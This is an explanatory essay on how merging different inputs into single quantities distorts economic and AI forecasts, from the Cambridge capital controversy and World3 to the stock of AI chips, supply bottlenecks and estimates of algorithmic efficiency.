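Joan Robinson, at Cambridge in England, started the capital controversy in 1953 by asking in what unit economists measure capital. Labour comes in hours and land in acres, but capital consists of looms, lorries and blast furnaces, which a statistician can add up only by their value in money. That value includes a profit for the firms that made them, so it changes with the rate of profit even if every machine stays the same. Robinson concluded that the quantity of capital cannot explain the rate of profit, because one has to know the rate of profit before one can measure the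 quantity. Solow and Paul Samuelson, at MIT in the American Cambridge, defended the aggregate, and the argument went on for two decades. (Felipe and McCombie add that Robinson was too generous to labour, since an hour of her own work was hardly the same input as an hour of Britney Spears's.)

The result that embarrassed the American side most was reswitching. Samuelson, who conceded the point in 1966, gave an example with two ways of making the same product. Method A needs 7 units of labour two years before the product is ready. Method B needs 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. The producer must earn the going rate of profit on wages paid in advance, so the cost of each method, in multiples of the wage, depends on that rate:

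| Rate of profit | Cost of method A | Cost of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 |
| 75% | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 28 | 28 |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 |

Method A is cheaper when the rate of profit is below 50 per cent or above 100 per cent, and method B is cheaper in between. In a textbook production function, a lower rate of profit always favours the method that uses more capital. In this example, neither method can be consistently identified as the one that uses more capital.

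Few economists disputed the logic, but many doubted that it mattered. According to Felipe and McCombie, Joseph Stiglitz dismissed reswitching as empirically unimportant, and C. E. Ferguson admitted that until the evidence was in, relying on the aggregate theory was "a matter of faith". Luigi Pasinetti, on the English side of the debate, replied that such cases can also occur in detailed models, so aggregation does not cause them. Fisher thought such cases undermined macroeconomics but left the theory of individual firms intact. Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, consider the underlying questions unresolved, including what explains and justifies the return to capital.

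Someone forecasting AI needs a unit of measurement, though not a theory of profit. The dollar value of a stock of chips can fall when chips get cheaper, even though every chip is still running.

### Why a good fit proves little

The practical defence of aggregate functions was that they fit the data. Fisher tested this defence in 1971 with simulated economies, each made up of a few firms with different Cobb-Douglas functions, so that no aggregate function existed. An aggregate Cobb-Douglas function still predicted wages well whenever labour's share of income happened to stay roughly constant. Fisher concluded that the constant share caused the good fit, and that economists were wrong to use the function to explain the constant share.

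Simple accounting goes a long way towards explaining this. Economists measure an economy's output in money, as value added, which by definition equals wages plus profits. Suppose labour receives 75 per cent of it every year, for whatever reason, while the wage rises by 2 per cent a year and the rate of profit stays put. Then

growth of output = 1.5% + 0.75 × growth of labour + 0.25 × growth of capital.

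A Cobb-Douglas economy whose technology improves by 1.5 per cent a year has exactly the same equation, but here the equation follows from bookkeeping and holds whatever the technology is. *How sound are the foundations of the aggregate production function?* traces the argument to Phelps Brown and credits Herbert Simon and Anwar Shaikh with developing it. In 1974 Shaikh invented an economy in which the points on a graph of output and capital per worker spelled HUMBUG, and fitted a Cobb-Douglas function to it almost perfectly.

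Solow objected that Shaikh had guaranteed the result by first using the income shares to strip out technical change. With an ordinary steady trend for technology, the HUMBUG data fitted badly. This is a fair reply to Shaikh's demonstration, because it shows that a good fit is not automatic and requires wages and profit rates to follow a path that the modeller's trend can match. But in real economies they often do, and then the accounting alone produces a good fit, so the fit is no evidence about technology.

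The economist Jonathan Temple accepts that the argument deserves to be better known but thinks its supporters have exaggerated its scope. Felipe and McCombie replied in 2012 that it applies to every form of aggregate function, Cobb-Douglas or not, as long as the data are monetary values. They see no such problem when output is a count of identical widgets and the inputs are also physical quantities. Numbers of chips or operations per second are closer to this case than dollars are. But the argument casts doubt on estimates like the economy-wide elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and colleagues used to justify GATE's default.

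### Rigid firms in a flexible economy

Even where an aggregate function exists, it may not resemble the technology of any firm. In Hendrik Houthakker's classic 1955 example, an industry consists of many small producers. Each has a fixed capacity and needs labour and machinery in fixed proportions, so σ is zero for each producer. Some need a lot of labour per unit of output and others a lot of machinery. A producer operates only if the price of the product covers its costs. When wages fall, idle producers that need a lot of labour start up, and the industry uses more labour relative to machinery, even though no producer has changed its method.

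If capacity follows a certain power-law distribution across producers, the industry's total output follows a Cobb-Douglas function exactly, with σ equal to 1. In the simplest case, capacity is spread evenly over all combinations of labour and capital requirements, and output is proportional to labour^(1/3) × capital^(1/3). Doubling both inputs then raises output only 1.6-fold, because the producers that begin operating are less efficient than those already operating.

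A survey of these producers would correctly find no substitution between labour and capital, even though a study of the whole industry would also be correct in finding plenty. The exponents of the industry's production function reflect how capacity is distributed among producers, so they would change if new kinds of producer entered. An elasticity estimated before AI could therefore become outdated even if every existing firm carried on as before.

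Baqaee and Farhi's *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* generalises Houthakker's approach. Its formulas express the whole economy's elasticities of substitution in terms of those of individual producers and the trade between them. This answers part of the older criticism, because the aggregate function is derived rather than assumed. But the formulas require a great deal of data about producers, which nobody can have yet for industries that AI has still to create.

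### Small improvements and large ones

Suppose a product takes two equally important kinds of work, design and testing, and AI improves only design. The table gives total output relative to its starting level.

| How the two combine | Design 10% better | Design twice as good | Design ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.050 | 1.50 | 5.5 |
| σ = 1 | 1.049 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.048 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
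| Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures in the last column are the arithmetic mean, geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum of 10 and 1, and they match the earlier table for the CES function. So a claim that technology has improved by some amount "on average" has no definite meaning unless we know how the parts combine. For a 10 per cent improvement, the choice of average hardly matters, except with fixed proportions.

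Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one industry's productivity raises total output by the size of the improvement times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If design's sales equal half of GDP, a 1 per cent improvement in its productivity raises output by 0.5 per cent. No other feature of the economy affects this result, including who supplies whom and how easily one input replaces another. The exception is when inputs must be used in fixed proportions, because output then has a kink at the starting point and the theorem needs a smooth curve. For small changes, the theorem is about the best justification aggregation could have.

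Applying the rule to a tenfold improvement assumes that the shares stay constant, which is the Cobb-Douglas case and gives 3.2. If σ is below 1, design's share of spending shrinks as design improves, and each further improvement counts for less. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to cover such changes. It finds that the details the theorem lets one ignore, above all the elasticities of substitution and the links between industries, become crucial once a shock is large.

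Baqaee and Farhi's best-known case is oil. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reproduces their chart of spending on crude oil relative to world output, which rose from about 2 per cent in 1970 to about 7.5 per cent around 1980. An estimate of the damage based on the 1970 share would have been much too low, because each lost barrel did far more damage by the end of the decade. The average of the two shares is about 2.4 times the 1970 figure. In their full calculation, Baqaee and Farhi find that accounting for the rise in oil's share almost triples the estimated impact of the oil shocks on world output.

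The same mechanism works slowly in ordinary growth. Industries that improve quickly shrink as a share of spending, so slower ones make up more of the total. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. Change was gradual in those decades, whereas forecasts of AI often involve improvements of a thousandfold or more in some inputs and none in others.

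### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

A model with a few worldwide stocks produced a famous forecast half a century before GATE. Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded the modelling method of system dynamics, published a model of the world in 1971. A team at MIT led by Dennis and Donella Meadows then built a successor, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome.

World3's main stocks were population, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources. A single resource stock represented oil, copper, phosphate and all other non-renewable resources, and a single pollution stock covered many unrelated substances. In the standard run, population and capital grow exponentially until easily extracted resources run short. Extraction then takes a growing share of capital, leaving too little to replace what wears out. Industrial output falls as a result,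 followed by food production and eventually population.

The Meadows team updated the model twenty years later in *Beyond the Limits*, changing little of its structure. In the new baseline, as Nordhaus (1992) summarises it in *Lethal Model 2*, food production per person would peak in 1994 and fall by 40 per cent over the next three decades. Industrial production per person would peak around 2010 and shrink by about 4 per cent a year. Population would grow until about 2035 and fall by more than half by 2100. The team reported that collapse was by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs, but running one model many times tests its parameters much better than its structure.

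The Yale economist William Nordhaus criticized Forrester's model in "Measurement without Data" (1973). Ugo Bardi, a physical chemist who sides with Forrester, recounts the dispute in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), on the website Resilience. Nordhaus complained that none of the model's 43 variables or 22 non-linear relationships came from data or empirical studies. He thought one equation implied that doubling the number of blast furnaces and ore fields would quadruple pig iron output. He also plotted birth rates against income in several countries and found that they looked nothing like Forrester's assumption. *Dr Keen* (2020), on the Australian website MacroBusiness, reprints a passage in which Nordhaus asked whether anyone's economic predictions for the next 130 years deserve to be taken seriously. Bardi replies that Nordhaus himself later built a very long-range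 model for climate change.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had isolated the birth-rate equation, held food, pollution and crowding constant, and compared the result with data in which all three varied. When they ran the complete model, birth rates varied with income roughly as they did in the data. They were right about the comparison, but a rough match is a weak test of the model. Bardi says only that the other equations would correct the pig iron result. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the research organisation RAND, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the model's suitability for policy.

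A group at the University of Sussex examined World3 sector by sector in *Models of Doom* (1973). They objected to the merging of pollutants that behave differently, and to world averages that hid the differences between rich and poor regions. World3 had no steady technical progress in finding resources or controlling pollution. In their most damaging experiment, the Sussex group changed the model's structure by adding some, and the collapse receded or disappeared. The Meadows team replied that technology could not be relied on to outpace exponential growth for ever. Each side had built its own view of technology into the equations, so running the model could not show which view was right.

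Robinson's question about units came up again with *Beyond the Limits*, which proposed to stabilise the world at an industrial output of $350 per person and equated this with South Korea's level. Nordhaus put South Korea's GDP per person at $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that this reduced the discrepancy with rich-country incomes from a factor of 58 to a factor of 11. The model also had no variable for "production of consumer goods".

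Later comparisons with data have been more favourable to World3 than the economists were. Graham Turner, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, found in 2008 that thirty years of data followed the standard run fairly closely. Gaya Herrington found in 2021 that the data came closest to two other scenarios, one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which technology prevents the worst of it. But these scenarios barely diverge before about 2020, so agreement up to then supports only the growth phase, which nobody disputed. The 1992 predictions for specific dates have been less accurate. World food production per person has risen since 1994, and industrial production per person did not start shrinking by 4 per cent a year after 2010.

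### The case for small models

Nordhaus did not want a more detailed World3. With about 150 variables it was already too complicated for him, and he had to work out the equations from a computer program because the books did not print them. In a remark that Bardi quotes as a retreat from the 1973 attack, he called its behaviour "not fully understood (or even understandable) by anyone, either authors or critics". His alternative was a single equation,

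output = technology × labour^0.6 × resources^0.1 × land^0.1 × capital^0.2,

with land fixed, capital in proportion to output, and a steadily shrinking supply of resources. Suppose population grows by 1 per cent a year and the use of resources falls by 1 per cent a year. Income per person then keeps rising if technology improves by more than 0.3 per cent a year, a modest requirement.

The exponents stay constant only if σ is 1. Nordhaus points out that if σ is lower, the exponent on the slowest-growing input rises towards 1. Here that input is resources, and in the long run technology would have to improve by more than 2 per cent a year. The disagreement between optimists and pessimists therefore depends largely on two numbers, the rate of technical progress and the ease of replacing natural resources, which a reader can work out by hand. World3 contained the same assumptions, but they were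 scattered among 150 variables.

A more detailed model also needs more parameter values. Two inputs have one elasticity of substitution between them, but ten inputs form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, each with its own elasticity. Nobody can measure most of these, so a modeller who splits a variable into a hundred parts usually has to guess or give every pair the same value, as GATE does with tasks. The extra variables may then add precision that the evidence does not support.

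Tests on past data give mixed results on whether detailed models outperform aggregate ones. In 1960, Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches studied investment by eight large American companies and found that one equation for total investment explained it at least as well as eight separate equations added together, because the errors in the separate equations were worse than the error from aggregation. In 2003, Massimiliano Marcellino, James Stock and Mark Watson found the opposite for the euro area, where forecasts built up country by country tended to beat forecasts from area-wide data. Two years later, Kirstin Hubrich found no reliable gain from forecasting the components of euro-area inflation separately.

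These forecasts covered months or a few years, in economies whose make-up changed slowly. In a history of macroeconomic modelling, the econometrician David Hendry (2020) distinguishes the flaws in a model that matter for forecasting from those that do not, and in much of his work he blames failed forecasts on sudden shifts in the data. A model with badly merged variables can therefore forecast well for years, as long as the merged parts keep growing at similar rates. When a forecast depends on one part growing a thousand times faster than another, the modeller can at least split that variable in two, try several values of σ between the parts, and see how far the forecast date moves.

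## Chips, power and factories as one stock of compute

Compute should be among the easiest quantities in these models to add up. Chips are physical objects, companies report how many they sell, and each type has a published maximum speed. Epoch AI uses these speeds to convert every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a leading AI chip released in 2022) with the same peak speed. The stock then follows an accounting equation:

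compute at the end of the year = compute at the start + (spending × performance per dollar) − depreciation.

This is the hardware part of GATE's equation, and each of its terms merges things that behave differently.

### One year of the equation

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Sales in 2025 therefore added about 13.3 million to a stock of 6.7 million. The big cloud companies' capital spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year, and a dollar was buying about 30 per cent more computation each year. If both trends hold through 2026, additions rise by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2, to about 29 million. The table shows the resulting growth in the stock, along with the growth under two other assumptions about spending.

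| Spending in 2026 | Growth with no depreciation | Growth with 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Up 70% | 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Unchanged | 1.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Down by half | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |

Even if spending doesn't change, the stock almost doubles in a year, ignoring depreciation, because one year's purchases are so large compared with everything sold before. This effect fades within a few years. If spending stays flat for long enough, the stock grows only as fast as chips improve, by about 30 per cent a year.

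Forecasters who extrapolate the growth of the stock can miss a slowdown in additions. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI's hardware page, *AI chips*, put the growth of additions since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year, reaching about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

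Performance per dollar also depends on whose chips people buy. In 2025, additions to the stock of compute grew 2.7-fold, more than the 2.2-fold that the trends in spending and cost imply. A change in the mix of suppliers could explain part of the difference. In Epoch AI's sales data for late 2024, an H100 cost $25,000, whereas the TPU v6e, which Google designs itself, cost about $4,400 per H100-equivalent. The H100's price includes Nvidia's profit, an example of the problem Robinson saw in measuring capital in money. If buyers switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's, performance per dollar rises without any technical progress.

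### Old chips, idle chips and different jobs

GATE removes 30 per cent of all chips every year, including new ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and older chips keep doing other work after that. If every chip worked for exactly four years and then retired, depreciation would hardly matter at present, because in a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3 per cent of everything sold to date. At 1.3-fold growth they would make up 35 per cent, so the choice of depreciation rule matters more in forecasts of a slowdown.

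Some of the chips sold are not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were.

Converting everything to H100-equivalents also assumes that one chip can substitute for another at the same rate in every job. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed, but a chip running a finished model spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This is Leontief's problem with old and new chips again. Forecasting how many digital workers the world can run therefore requires a different measure of the same hardware than forecasting the largest possible training run.

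### Shortages that take turns

In an AI chip, advanced packaging joins a logic die, which does the arithmetic, to high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became scarce instead. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to continue through 2027 and logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

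One would expect this pattern from inputs that work only in fixed proportions. The invented example below shows how many chips, in millions, each component's supply could support.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Memory | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Logic | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| Chips built | 10 | 18 | 27 |

Chip output grows by 80 per cent and then by 50 per cent, but the supply of logic grows by less than 10 per cent a year throughout and limits chip output from the third year. Someone with data only on finished chips would miss this limit and expect fast growth to continue. More packaging capacity would raise output a great deal in the first year but not at all in the third.

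A shortage of memory prevents companies from building chips, so in the equation memory limits the flow of new chips. Power instead limits how much of the stock can run, because during a power shortage finished chips stay in a warehouse until a connection is ready.

Depreciation also depends on whether power or chips are scarce. When power is scarce, it makes sense to replace old chips early, because the computation leading chips do per watt rises by about 40 per cent a year. When chips are scarce, owners keep old ones running. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Meta planned to use some older data centres for longer because it could not get enough memory for new servers. The H100 also cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, although newer chips were much faster.

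According to CNAS, power was the most common limit on new AI capacity in 2024 and 2025, and chip supply became the tightest limit in 2026. This varies by company. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. A power shortage can also lead to a chip shortage, because companies that expect to lack power order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

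### A rising cost curve or a wall

GATE represents these limits with one smooth cost curve. Tripling the chip stock in a year costs 39 times the normal price per chip on that curve. The world's stock tripled in 2025, but prices rose nowhere near that much. Either GATE's "normal price" is far below anything buyers have paid, or the curve was much too steep for that year.

AI companies could expand quickly by taking capacity from other customers. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid smartphone makers for more. They had much less room to do this in packaging and memory, where Epoch AI estimates they used over 90 per cent of supply in 2025.

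Once buyers have taken the spare capacity, lead times matter more than price. TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging follows about 8 weeks before shipping. Installation at a data centre takes from a few weeks to three months. A new chip factory takes two to four years. CNAS reports that TSMC's most contested production lines were running near or above planned capacity from late 2025, and that long-term contracts made some capacity unavailable at any price. It adds that TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

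The limit on memory is somewhat flexible. Some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and analysts expected shortages and higher prices to shrink the personal computer market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026, which leaves more memory for AI. The supply curve may therefore be fairly flat while AI is a small customer, then very steep once AI has taken most of the capacity, until new factories open. A smooth curve fitted to the whole period would be too steep in the early years and too flat in the later ones.

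During the steep phase, spending and performance per dollar are no longer independent. If buyers spend 70 per cent more but factories can supply only 50 per cent more computation, the rest of the extra money raises the price of computation by 13 per cent. Supply depends on how much chipmakers invested two to four years earlier. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though spending on AI chips was already rising rapidly. A model with a single stock of compute can't represent this delay. It needs a second stock for factory capacity, with its own investment decisions.

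A shortage of a component should also raise its share of spending, as happened with oil in the 1970s. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025. Part of that rise is due to chips containing more memory rather than to scarcity. But a model that fixed memory's share at its early 2024 level would already understate the effect of the next shortage.

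### Training, experiments and running models

The companies that own or rent these chips divide them between final training runs, research experiments and running finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models. About 10 per cent of the research money paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. These figures come from documents shown to investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

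Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final training runs took 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. The shares would probably be higher if measured in operations, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

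A company can therefore train a much larger model without buying more chips. Raising the final run's share of the research budget from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the run's compute, equivalent to about nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Final runs could grow at most tenfold this way, and that would leave no research budget for testing the methods used in them.

The compute used to train a model can also fall while a developer's total compute rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Forecasters who equated capability with the size of the final training run would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model, and total compute alone would not have shown them that OpenAI was allocating its compute differently.

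Companies' shares of compute also change. OpenAI's share rose in 2025 because its compute grew about fourfold while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of that year, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and models for images, biology or robots.

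Leading companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for long. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their use each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. A forecast based on leading companies' compute would then have to show slower growth, even if the total kept growing at the same rate.

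### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable AI systems. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

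In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through the research equation, with experiment compute as the only form of research effort, so in the long run it grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If the split between training and experiments stays constant,

growth of the horizon = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute,

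where k is the percentage by which 1 per cent more training compute lengthens the horizon when algorithms stay the same. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

In OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, a tenfold increase in compute went with a horizon roughly ten times longer. Whitfill and colleagues estimate k at about 0.45, so ten times more training compute would by itself make the horizon only 2.8 times longer. They attribute the rest to algorithms improved by more experiments.

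The projection uses OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025, and assumes that the final year's growth rate continues after that. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems then reach a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If they must succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years.

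Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Suppose growth drops to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 would then arrive at the start of 2032, three years late, and one due at the start of 2030 would arrive at the start of 2036, six years late. If horizons grow faster than the seven-month trend before the slowdown begins, some milestones arrive before it and are not delayed.

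To test whether k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. Horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When they let k decline to match this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven, though two model families are thin evidence for a quantity that affects the forecast this much.

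The assumption about research effort matters even more. If only experiment compute produces better algorithms, AI researchers cannot speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips, and a software intelligence explosion is impossible, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. In a variant of their model that adds human staff, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50, but staff numbers keep growing at their recent pace and AI does not add to them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the seven-month trend, predicted that companies would partly offset a compute shortage by investing more in algorithms. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, such investment helps only if it pays for more experiments.

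Compute, OpenAI's staff and horizons all grew steadily, so the historical data cannot settle which view is right. Either compute or staff, or a combination of the two, would fit the trend in horizons about equally well until one of them slows down. The assumption of a constant split between training and experiments is also doubtful after GPT-5.

### Who pays for the chips

Spending is a single term in the accounting equation, but the money comes from sources that can run out at different times. One source is AI revenue, which companies use to rent or buy more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which allowed it to expand quickly. Compute financed this way can keep growing as long as customers' spending does, but Epoch AI considers that quarter's pace almost certainly unsustainable.

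Investors can pay for chips long before customers do. In 2024 OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion and, on Epoch AI's estimate, spent nearly $7 billion on compute, so investors had to cover the difference and its other costs. This funding depends on what investors expect AI to earn later, and it can stop within months if they change their minds. In GATE, the planner's expectations never change unless the modeller switches on the uncertainty setting. If investors did lose confidence, the stock of compute would keep growing for some time, but much more slowly, as in the lower rows of the spending table.

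Investors who are confident about AI can pay more for existing chips, but the number of chips in 2028 also depends on whether chipmakers share their confidence. Memory companies have gone bankrupt after building factories for demand that disappeared, and the number of significant producers has fallen from more than twenty in the 1990s to three main ones. TSMC's chief executive said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real. According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

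The largest cloud companies have also paid for chips out of profits from older businesses, but capital spending now takes most of those profits. In 2026, total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. If it kept growing by 70 per cent a year while the world economy grew by 3 per cent, it would reach 10 per cent of output in less than five years. That share has to stop rising at some point, and spending can then grow only as fast as the economy.

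With 3 per cent economic growth and chips that improve by 30 per cent a year, the compute stock would eventually grow by about 34 per cent a year, doubling roughly every two years and five months. Faster growth would require a feedback loop in which AI raises economic output and higher output leads to more compute, which Cunningham and colleagues also include in one of their models. For compute to keep growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year on a fixed share of output, with chips improving at their present rate, the world economy would have to grow by more than 90 per cent a year.

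## Hardware and algorithms merged into effective compute

The time-horizon forecast of Whitfill and colleagues multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, as GATE and the Full Takeoff Model do. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it triples if a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute.

The performance of language models is usually measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

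Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either has the same effect. A forecaster who knows how capability rises with compute therefore needs no separate estimate of how it rises with better algorithms. Effective compute also gives forecasters a way to measure algorithmic progress, which nobody can observe directly. If capability rose as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would produce, but compute grew only fourfold, they attribute the remaining factor of three to algorithms. Economists estimate technical progress in the same way, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain.

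### A gain worth the same at every scale

Multiplying hardware by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute assumes that an algorithmic gain is worth the same at every scale. An algorithm that is ten times better must be worth ten times the chips, both to a student with one chip and to a company with a hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows this as two parallel lines on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, with the better algorithm's line further to the left. If that line is also steeper, the saving depends on the size of the training run, so efficiency has no single value, just as Leontief's new chips had no fixed value in terms of old ones.

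The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They also tried versions in which progress changes how steeply performance improves with compute, but left this out of their main model because the fitted changes were tiny. However, compute rose over those years, so a gain that grows with compute looks much like one that grows with time, and it takes an experiment to separate them reliably.

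### Rebuilding old models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes they tested, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than half the compute.

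The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains implied that all the changes, including the change of architecture, would make training 21.7 times more efficient, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested them together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only some of their parts at a time brought the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 that they attribute to Ho's team.

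They then trained LSTMs, the standard networks for language before 2017, and Transformers, on which nearly all current language models are based, at a range of sizes. Avoidable loss, the part above a minimum that no model can go below, fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for the LSTM and compute^−0.093 for the Transformer. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14 per cent of this loss for an LSTM and 19 per cent for a Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

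Extended to the compute of leading models in 2023, these lines give the following breakdown:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The small-scale figure matches a 76-fold gain over eleven years, but the latest version of the paper gives 2.1-fold for the frontier. The small-scale and frontier figures are not quite comparable, because the 76-fold total includes better data and tokenisation and the 3,360-fold frontier total does not. Without them, the small-scale gain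 is about 16-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

Cunningham and colleagues say this work shows conclusively that simple multiplication is wrong. The slopes differ clearly in the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that they extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two slopes were 25 per cent smaller, the total gain would be 485-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. If it were 25 per cent larger, the gain would be about 36,000-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. Few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better training settings might also narrow the gap.

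The experiments also partly support the usual assumption of multiplication. A Transformer without the later improvements had nearly the same slope as a modern one, with an exponent of 0.089 compared with 0.093, so multiplication would have been a fair approximation for those improvements. It failed mainly for one change of architecture and one change in how developers balance model size and data.

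Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts for each piece of text, may be another exception. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that they also gain more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites estimates of sevenfold and twentyfold for large training runs. By contrast, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, claims that removing poor-quality text helps small training runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

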